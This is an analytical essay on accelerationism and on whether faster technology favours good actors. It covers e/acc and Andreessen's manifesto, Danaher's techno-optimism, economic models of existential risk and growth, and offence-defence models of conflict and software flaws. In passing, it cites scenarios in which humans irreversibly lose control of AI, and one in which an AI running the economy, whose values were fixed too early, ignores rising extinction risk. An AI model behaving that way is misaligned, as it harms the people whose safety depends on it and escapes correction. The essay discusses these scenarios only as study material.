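# Technological accelerationism and whether a new equilibrium will favour the good actors

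## What accelerationists expect and who the good actors are

Technological accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological change. Older, philosophical versions aimed at capitalism as a whole, with technology as its engine, and accelerationists have never agreed what the speed is for. Some hope to get beyond capitalism, others want a richer version of it, and a few do not mind if machines succeed human beings. (The word also names a violent neo-Nazi current, the subject of GNET's *From Active Clubs to ‘Acceleration Clubs’* (2026), which is a separate matter.)

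Many people who want faster technological progress accept that it causes disruption, which can include putting people out of work or giving criminals a tool before anyone has a defence against it. They expect the disruption to pass, and they expect well-meaning people to end up better off than those who would do harm. This view is also common among people who don't use the word accelerationism. In 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic made a similar prediction about software security.

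The transition period is the time between a technology's arrival and the new settled state. That state is an equilibrium if no side gains by changing what it does, so it lasts until conditions change.

### From Marx to Nick Land

The critic Steven Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit* (2015), credits Benjamin Noys with coining "accelerationism" in 2010 as a label for a current in French philosophy of the 1960s and 1970s. Shaviro explains it as the idea that the only way out of capitalism is through it, because capitalism pushed to its extreme will give way to something else. He traces the idea to Marx, who held that capitalism unleashes productive forces, that its property relations later hold them back, and that an era of revolution then begins. In 1972 Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wrote of the need to "accelerate the process", the line that later accelerationists quote most. Shaviro thinks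 these accelerationists stretched its meaning. Deleuze and Guattari were arguing against the economist Samir Amin, who wanted developing countries to withdraw from the world market, and they also held that capitalism puts up new barriers as fast as it removes old ones.

The British philosopher Nick Land dropped that second half in the 1990s. He welcomed capital as an alien force and described its history as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. He promised humans no benefit at the end of this process.

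In their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek instead want the left to take over capitalism's most advanced technology and use it for common ends. On this view, the problem is who owns the technology rather than the technology itself. Shaviro illustrates the idea with Fredric Jameson's remarks on Wal-Mart, whose global distribution system a communist society might be glad to inherit because it could free people from much pointless work.

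### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began at least half as a joke. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 and later admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement to do the most good, whose members helped build the field of AI safety. In a March 2023 conversation, which diyhpl.us (2023) transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalled that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control other people's lives.

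The founders had set out their tenets in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), published on Jezos's newsletter. It advises letting the free market discover what a new technology is good for, and argues that regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of experiments. This advice rests on a declared faith in adaptation, which the founders support by appealing to thermodynamics, and on an idea drawn from Land that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The founders do not reject all work on safety. According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, called reliability engineering valuable while hoping that the "apocalyptoids" would lose.

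The best-known statement of this outlook is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. As evidence, he cites the Green Revolution as a solution to starvation, electric light to darkness, and vaccines to pandemics. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, with the rest going to everyone else. He argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle, "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among his enemies,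 and Adam Smith, both e/acc founders and Nick Land among his patron saints.

Land is an odd choice of saint for Andreessen, who writes that all the machines "work for us". Andreessen keeps Land's idea of a self-reinforcing loop of markets and technology but expects the opposite outcome. More important for the question of good and bad actors, the successes Andreessen cites are against cold, darkness and hunger, which cannot buy new technology and use it to fight back as a criminal or a hostile government can. Those successes are therefore good evidence that technology beats nature, but much weaker evidence that it helps one group of people against another.

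In American politics the accelerationists did well for a while. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future; Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls the speech. When President Trump signed his AI Action Plan on stage that July, Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for accelerationists. The mood has since changed. Platformer writes of the belief that people overstate AI's dangers as one that was common among Trump officials "then", and 404 Media, in *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, holds the accelerationists themselves responsible. ("Decel", for decelerationist, is the movement's own insult.)

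Few people still put "e/acc" after their names in 2026, but the outlook has lasted better. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it republished the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it. In one offshoot, defensive accelerationism (d/acc), Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power.

### Who the good actors are

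Whether the good actors will come out ahead depends on who they are, and accelerationists give different answers, sometimes within one essay.

In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen conceded that AI makes cybercrime easier but replied, according to Fortune (2023), that people could also use AI for defence, by building systems that let them verify who they are and which content is real. The good actors here are people defending themselves against criminals. By the end of the essay, where the slogan is "We win, they lose", the good actors are Western countries racing China.

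Andreessen writes in the manifesto that technologically strong democracies safeguard liberty and peace, while weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. Unlike the claim about defenders, this implies that technology favours whichever side has more of it, so democracies need to stay ahead. If autocracies accelerate just as fast, the argument gives democracies no advantage in the new equilibrium.

Some accelerationists see ordinary people as the good actors and elites as the bad ones, but they disagree about who the elites are. For the founders of e/acc, they are would-be hall monitors, and for Andreessen they include unelected, credentialed experts. Williams and Srnicek blame the owners of capital, who include Andreessen. Some of those who influenced this milieu want a new elite rather than none. The blogger Curtis Yarvin, for example, would hand the United States to a chief executive who ruled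 as a monarch. Tech Policy Press describes how accelerationism in the style of Yarvin and Land spread into arguments about AI and into party politics.

The widest version of the distinction is between humanity and machines, or at least concerns whether humanity will still exist to benefit. Andreessen sides firmly with humanity, but the founders of e/acc do so less firmly. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms on its way to the stars. Someone with this view could consider a future without people a success.

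These answers can conflict over a single case. The United States once treated cryptographic code as a munition and controlled its export, and The New Atlantis recounts how technologists campaigned for the right to share it across borders. Free export is clearly a gain if the good actors are citizens who want privacy from their governments. It looks worse if they are democracies or police forces, because autocracies and criminals get the code too. A broad definition would count as good actors those whose success would benefit people at large. That excludes Land's capital and probably Yarvin's monarch, but it leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. A claim that "the good actors win" has no definite meaning until its author says who they are and whom they beat.

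### What a techno-optimist has to show

John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* sets out what an argument for such a view would need. It defines techno-optimism as the stance that good prevails over bad, now or in the future, and that technology plays a key part in bringing this about. Things can improve without good prevailing. If the world is bad on balance and a new technology gives everyone an extra ice cream each week, the world is slightly better, but optimism about it is still a mistake. Similarly, in a contest between people, defenders can have better tools than they had ten years ago and still be losing.

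Danaher's argument has four premises. The facts premise states what is or will be the case, and the values premise lists the standards for judging those facts. The evaluation premise is that the good probably prevails by those standards, and the technology premise is that technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* fits the pattern. Its facts are some 250 to 300 years of data on lifespans, child mortality, poverty and much else. Pinker judges them by many values, so a critic who dislikes one still has to deal with the rest. He concludes that the good now prevails by a wide margin, and that technology is the immediate cause, with Enlightenment ideas behind it.

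Techno-optimism has strong, moderate and weak forms. In the strong form, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In the moderate form, the good is more likely than not to prevail, and technology plays an important part. In the weak form, it is only possible that the good will prevail, and by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive.

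Danaher rejects the strong form, mainly because nobody has the facts about the future that it requires. He cites Michael Keary, who criticises climate models for assuming smooth technological growth when past growth was uneven and owed a good deal to luck. Danaher thinks predictions about technology are dubious beyond a few years. He calls this objection "in a sense, unassailable", and it applies equally to confident pessimists.

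Danaher considers another objection that bears directly on good actors. Material technology can serve good or ill, so something has to select the uses that benefit people. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what the majority prefers, scientific institutions what replicates and satisfies other experts, and regulators what complies with the rules. Danaher points out that none of them selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail. Andreessen would answer that markets turn self-interest to everyone's benefit without requiring anyone to be well-intentioned. Danaher accepts that what sells is roughly correlated with what is good, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how strong the correlation is. It probably varies with the product, since a buyer and a seller can both gain from a trade whose purpose is to harm somebody else.

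Danaher instead defends a modest techno-optimism that depends on human agency. He argues that it is rational to believe technology may help the good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together, including the institutions they build. In his view, believing they can succeed makes people more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. To support the claim that belief aids success, he cites psychological research that found better outcomes among patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed in their own capacity to do well, and among people who idealised their romantic partners. These studies are thin support for a claim about humanity, because a patient's hope does not have to overcome an opponent who is just as hopeful. Still, the modest view depends little on them, and its main point, that people would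 have to bring about a good outcome and could fail, holds without them.

### The argument in four steps

Danaher's premises leave out two things that an accelerationist needs. They contain nothing about the cost of getting to the good future, and nothing about speed, since technology could play a key role at any pace. With those added, the expectation becomes an argument in four steps:

- (a) After a disruptive technology arrives, a new equilibrium will follow.
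- (b) In that equilibrium the good actors will hold the advantage.
- (c) The damage during the transition period will be bearable.
- (d) Going faster helps, by bringing the equilibrium sooner, improving it, or reducing the damage on the way.

Not every accelerationist would accept all four steps. Andreessen writes of an upward spiral that continues forever, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the founders of e/acc, calls keeping humanity in "a static equilibrium" a recipe for catastrophic failure. These views conflict with step (a) less than they seem to, because an equilibrium between attackers and defenders concerns which side has the advantage. Both sides can keep improving their tools while the balance between them stays the same.

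The argument needs all four steps, and none of them follows from the others. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. Someone can therefore find each step plausible and still be wrong to expect the conclusion.

Carlota Perez's work, summarised in The New Atlantis, supports the expectation that an equilibrium will arrive. She studied steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and digital communication. In each case she found a breakthrough, a long build-up, a financial frenzy and a crash, and then a period in which society absorbed the technology. The cycle took roughly fifty years. Shaviro is much more doubtful. He argues that the future is uncertain in a way that probabilities can't capture, that neither markets nor planners are likely to reach an equilibrium, and that crisis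 has become chronic. After 2008, for example, the US government rescued the banks, which went back to the practices that had caused the collapse. Perez has the better evidence, though only a handful of cases, and her timescale raises a problem for accelerationists. If absorbing a technology takes decades and the next upheaval arrives within a few years, society may never settle, and going faster could undermine the equilibrium on which the rest of their argument depends.

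Even if a new equilibrium arrives, it may be bad. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to arm. If both disarm, each gets a benefit of 3. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Once both have armed, neither will disarm alone, because its benefit would fall from 1 to 0. Their situation is stable, although both would be better off if both disarmed. A dictatorship can be stable in the same way if every citizen who resists alone goes to prison. Stability means only that nobody gains by changing course alone, so it is no evidence that the good actors are winning.

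Even if defenders were certain to prevail eventually, the damage before then might not be bearable. The transition might ruin a great many people who would not live to benefit from the outcome. At the extreme, a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to benefit from a later equilibrium.

Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to go slowly, if the defenders' advantage depends on work that takes time however good the technology is, such as passing laws or replacing old equipment. People can also want speed without having any view about equilibria. Andreessen, for example, points to the patients whom a delayed AI would fail to save. Saving them is a benefit that would start during the transition, and it would be a benefit whoever had the advantage afterwards.

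## Economic models of whether faster growth lowers total risk

A pause in technological progress would leave existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons, in place. If those dangers carry some chance of catastrophe every year, a slower route to a safer world means more years of exposure, and even a very cautious person might want to go faster. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, built an economic model of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). Their model is the strongest formal case for speed. They conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and also lowers total risk.

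These models concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They therefore bear mainly on two steps of the accelerationist argument: (c) that the damage along the way is bearable, and (d) that speed helps.

### Less time in danger

State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year with them brings some chance of a war. Transition risk is danger that comes from the step to a new technology, such as the first test of something whose effects nobody knows. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (The transition period can contain both.)

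Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone, and suppose that the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. Total danger is then the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels. If δ(A) is the yearly danger at technology level A, and s is the speed at which technology rises, the total is

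X = ∫ δ(A)/s dA.

Doubling the speed at every level halves the time spent at each, and so halves X. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the world must pass through three more stages before it is safe, each lasting 50 years, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05%. Summed over the years, the risk is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.175, which gives a survival chance of about 84%. At double speed, each stage lasts 25 years, the total is 0.0875 and the survival chance is about 92%. People living through the faster version would see the yearly risk double after 25 years instead of 50, and many would conclude that speed had made the world more dangerous, even though it had lowered the total risk over the whole path.

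If yearly risk never falls towards zero, total risk is usually infinite and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. A temporary speed-up in growth cannot then change whether it happens, though a permanent one sometimes can. Permanent stagnation also makes a catastrophe certain in this model, however low the yearly risk is when growth stops. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. Yearly risk might fall a great deal, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

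The result also applies only when everything accelerates at once. Faster work on vaccines has different effects from faster work on engineering viruses, and the model does not support a policy that speeds up only the second.

### Why danger might rise and then fall

Many people who worry about existential risk expect more advanced technology to be safer, though nothing so far gives a reason to expect this. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", through which some civilisations pass safely while others perish. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that risk will stay high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives, drop to a low level. Thorstad shows that if the risk of extinction instead stayed at 20% in every century for ever, the expected future would be worth only four more centuries like this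 one. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has little support.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to believe it, which is that safety is a luxury. Poor people have urgent uses for extra income, so they accept dangerous technologies that raise it. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more to them, so they will give up more income for protection. Danger therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Stokey and other economists had already described environmental damage this way.

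In the 2024 version, a planner decides each year what fraction x of possible consumption to keep, and sacrifices the rest for safety. The sacrifice can be spending, such as on pandemic detection, or a ban on a profitable but risky process. Yearly danger is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is again the level of technology. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the danger if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the danger to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and put the whole gain into safety would therefore consume as much as before and face half the danger. This is possible because β is larger than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise, the danger could fall only if consumption fell.

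How much the planner does to reduce danger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, where doubling a person's consumption divides the value of a further dollar by 2 to the power γ. If γ is above 1, the benefit of consumption approaches a ceiling, so a very rich society has little to gain by consuming more and a great deal to lose by dying. Danger then falls fast enough to keep the total danger over time finite. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption remains valuable enough that the planner keeps accepting danger, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

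The simulation starts in 1949, roughly when the superpowers could first fight a nuclear war, and assumes growth of 2% a year and a present danger of about 0.1% a year. It gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from the present onwards. A sudden leap ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling growth would at least halve the remaining danger, raising the chance of survival to about 81% or higher.

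These figures depend on parameters that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose. They set them so that danger would peak in about the hundredth year, around 2049, so the date is an assumption, not a forecast. With these parameters, danger in the long run falls by only 0.4% a year and takes over 170 years to halve, so most of the total risk comes after the peak. The model therefore doesn't support the hope that the time of perils will end within a decade or two.

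In the paper's model, growth lowers danger partly by bringing forward the day when the planner regulates severely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as saying that society should never sacrifice much for safety, and that their paper gives no reason to think so. Matt Clancy also takes the turn towards safety seriously in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

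### Transition risk and the best speed

Some dangers come from discovery itself. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one, and the economist Charles Jones has modelled it as Russian roulette. Suppose humanity is going to run ten risky experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. It has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Going faster brings the experiments forward but doesn't change the total risk. Stopping for good would lower it, because humanity would skip the remaining experiments.

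Faster growth does raise transition risk if experiments are more dangerous when people run them close together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. The December 2025 version covers this case in a passage that the business newsletter 2PM reproduces in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026). Yearly danger then rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiment, and the growth rate that minimizes total risk may be finite, though it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

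Suppose, purely for illustration, that total danger is 0.2/g + 0.05g, where g is the speed of technological progress and the present speed is 1. The first term is state risk, which falls as g rises. The second is transition risk, which rises with g, assuming that the yearly danger from experiments grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed then quadruples that yearly danger but halves the number of years, so transition risk doubles.

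| Speed g | State risk | Transition risk | Total danger | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 65% |

The best speed is 2, twice the present speed. Moving to it lowers total risk, but doubling the speed again would cancel the gain. If transition risk were four times as large, at 0.2g, the present speed would already be the best one, and if it were a quarter as large, the best speed would be 4. There is a best speed in each case, but whether the world should speed up from its present speed depends on the ratio between the two dangers, and nobody has measured either.

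Good policy can raise the best speed, because a society that faces more danger from rapid progress has more reason to take precautions. In the 2024 version, this effect considerably widens the conditions under which acceleration lowers transition risk, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates it. One programme that monitors wastewater for new diseases protects against many experiments at once, so protection is cheap when they run at the same time. That saving doesn't apply to safety equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

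### Safety that takes time

In slides for a January 2025 economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed three things someone would have to believe to want faster AI development purely for the sake of survival: that AI speeds up technology across the board, that danger depends mainly on the state of technology or at least does not rise much faster than proportionally with the pace of progress, and that policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety. Accepting all three would still not settle how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of it.

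The basic result holds even if policy is poor, as long as it is equally poor at each level of technology however fast the world gets there, because faster growth still shortens the exposure to risk. The result can fail when safety improves with time rather than with technology. Institutions may need years to learn, and a treaty may take a decade to negotiate whatever the state of technology.

The same slides contain an example in which faster growth is fatal for this reason. Danger at any moment is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1+t)², at a rate that technology does not affect. If technology grows as the square root of 1+t, total danger over time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, the policy factor shrinks too slowly to keep total danger finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

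Several economic models of AI from 2026 add this kind of learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. The scenario assumes a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed for eighteen months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down adds months of state risk, but it also gives the laboratory more time to build up safety knowledge.

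In one of the schedules Gan studies, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power has grown by then, it needs only a smaller share for development and can devote the rest to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. This result depends on safety research being productive enough, and Gan points out that nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. If the research achieves little, reaching the same level of protection could take years.

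*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) borrows the split between state and transition risk directly from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. As in their model, delay raises risk by adding months at each level of capability, and lowers it by giving safety knowledge more time to grow before the next. The paper also starts from the 75% figure, as does *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), so these models do not independently confirm that full speed is so dangerous. All count danger only during the period of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* explicitly assumes that the danger ends once development is complete, for example because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. This is an optimistic assumption about the equilibrium, and it makes any safe route there look more valuable than it would be if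 the danger continued.

These models are mathematically compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, but differ on where safety comes from. If it comes with wealth and better technology, people should pursue faster growth, but if it comes from months of work on each new danger, faster growth can leave that work unfinished.

### Coordination and the source of the danger

The assumption that a single planner weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's safety is a large one, since the world has about two hundred governments. Suppose a safety rule costs the country that adopts it 3 and is worth 1 to each of ten countries, including the adopter. A world planner would adopt the rule because the total benefit is 10, but a country acting alone would refuse because it would gain only 1.

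Growth can partly fix this failure. If people become rich enough to value the extra safety at 4 instead of 1, even a selfish country will adopt the rule. Rivalry between countries is harder to fix. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much they consume. Wealth does not obviously help with this problem, because a rich country has more to lose from conquest as well as from a global catastrophe.

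Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from the best, and cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that it is. They reply that a slowdown would reduce total danger only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. This fairly states what their opponents have to show. An arms race that lasted as long as the rivals did might well meet that condition, and it would also remove the main reason for expecting danger to fall.

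Thorstad objects to a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which existential risk depends on consumption. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad regards this model as the best argument for a time of perils, but replies that the growth of technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. For example, if the danger is that many people know how to make a deadly virus, a country could give up much of its consumption without becoming much safer.

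Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote to the 2024 version that they believe the new model withstands this criticism. They are partly right, because in the new model technology raises danger directly. But the planner still gains safety by giving up consumption, and Thorstad's doubt also applies to the assumption that β is larger than α, which guarantees that giving up enough will work.

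The blog post *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the older model by arguing that ideas alone do no direct damage, so a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build them. This is persuasive for weapons that require a large state programme, since a government can decide not to have one. It is much less persuasive for something a small group could make in secret, because society as a whole could no longer decide whether it gets made.

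With advanced AI, the planner may not be human. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine scenarios for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy. In one scenario, the side effects of growth accumulate until they threaten extinction. An AI in charge of the economy would presumably take that risk into account, but if its values became fixed before anyone understood that growth was causing the danger, it might underestimate the risk and never act on it. The risk would then keep rising past the point at which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would have begun to reduce it.

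Growiec and Prettner also find that a person weighing the benefits of such AI against extinction would rationally devote substantial resources to safety, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed it at all. This is consistent with the finding that slow growth can be dangerous, because refusing a technology avoids its dangers, while developing it slowly may only spread them over more years.

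### Whether progress brings the end forward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure success by the chance that a catastrophe never happens. If a catastrophe is certain, acceleration cannot make it more likely but can bring it sooner. They note that when γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy by taking it quickly to a permanently dangerous level of technology.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on the website of the research institute Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, institutions and moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been. Ord points out that humanity will end some day, and that the gain from the burst depends on whether it changes that date, even though the gain seems lasting if life keeps getting better.

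In a simple example, humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. The burst of progress skips the first of these years. If the end has a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, people gain a final year worth 6, and the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. If progress also brings the end forward, because people invent the thing that kills them a year earlier, they lose the first year and gain nothing, so the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14.

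Ord argues that historical evidence of rising living standards, such as the data Pinker relies on, cannot settle whether progress is good overall, because it does not show whether the improvement also brought the end closer. He does not claim that progress is bad, or that either kind of ending is more likely. In the example, the burst gains 5 if the date is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so it is worth having on average if the chance of a fixed date is above one in six. The better the final years would be, the smaller that chance needs to be. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* develops the general mathematics, in which the value of the future is the area under a curve of how well things go at each moment.

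State risk fits neither of Ord's two cases. Under state risk, a leap forward skips a year of danger along with a year of life, which improves the odds of reaching every later stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord among those who have noticed this. Ord's warning applies more directly to transition risk. In the ten-experiment case, going faster left the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, but any catastrophe would happen earlier, and everyone would lose the years in between. Going faster can therefore do harm even when the total risk is unchanged, although survivors benefit by reaching a better life sooner.

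### Survival under bad rulers

Humanity could also survive without good actors prevailing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of catastrophe covers any loss of welfare as complete and permanent as extinction. That would include a regime that made life permanently worthless for everyone, but not a stable dictatorship under which most people led tolerable lives. A rich dictator who wanted to stay alive would pay for protection against pandemics and nuclear war, so total risk could fall just as the model predicts.

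A faster path could thus be safer and still worse for good actors. At the illustrative speeds of 1 and 2, survival was 78% and 82%. Suppose good actors would hold the advantage in 90% of the surviving worlds at the lower speed but only 80% at the higher one, because whoever moved first could seize power before anyone organised against them. The chance of surviving with good actors ahead would then fall from about 70% to 66%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has one planner and no opponents, so it cannot show whether speed would have that effect. Testing this requires a model in which at least two sides, an attacker and a defender, both get the new technology.

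## Models of attack and defence

When a technology makes attackers and defenders more capable by the same factor, one side can still gain an advantage. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing effort on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. This is the best formal support for step (b) of the accelerationist argument, that the good actors will hold the advantage in the new equilibrium, but it applies only if the good actors are the ones defending.

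The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, for given spending on each side. Earlier writers often expressed it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not assume a fixed ratio. They use a contest function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then ask what happens when A and D grow in step. Investment can mean capability as well as money, so a tool that doubles everyone's ability to search for software flaws counts as doubling both sides' investment.

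### Gaps and saturation

A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop the invasion. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

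In one example from their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. Each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units a side, 1.2 units get through. With four, only 0.8 do. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any of them.

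At low force levels the attacker profits from thinly held points, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. At high levels the defender has covered everything, which they call defensive saturation. They list four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

- Local defence superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
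- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and to succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something substantial if it succeeds at even one.

The pattern can also arise without all four conditions. Saturation is the condition most likely to fail, and it probably does fail when a warship defends itself against missiles. If each interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time, and the ship fires one at every incoming missile, an average of two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. To prevent this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. More missiles on both sides therefore help the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they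 can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation there plausible but far from certain. Greater investment by both sides doesn't guarantee that a contest will eventually favour defence.

### Finding flaws in software

Software is a more promising case for the defender, because a given program contains a finite number of flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and both sides search at random. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the expected number of zero-days is

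E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. The middle column below gives the results for 100 flaws and equal effort. The right-hand column gives the results for an extension of the model in which the defender fixes only a fifth of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes a fifth of its finds |
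|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 |

The number of zero-days the attacker holds rises and then falls as both sides increase their effort, as the theory predicts, but the fall comes late. The attacker holds nine at an effort of 90, the same as at 10, so two sides that move from 10 to 90 pass through the peak and end up where they began. The defender is better off than before anyone had the new tools only when effort exceeds 90. At 99, the attacker can expect about one zero-day.

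An attacker may need only one flaw, though. If the defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds only ten, the attacker still has about a two-in-three chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla had argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. His argument holds in the model when effort is low, because if each side finds ten of the 100 flaws, they will have only about one in common.

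The assumption that both sides search at random may make these results too pessimistic. Automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that greater overlap in discoveries helps the defender. If both sides ran an identical tool that found the same 50 flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days, instead of the 25 expected from random searching. They therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, even though scale alone would favour the attacker.

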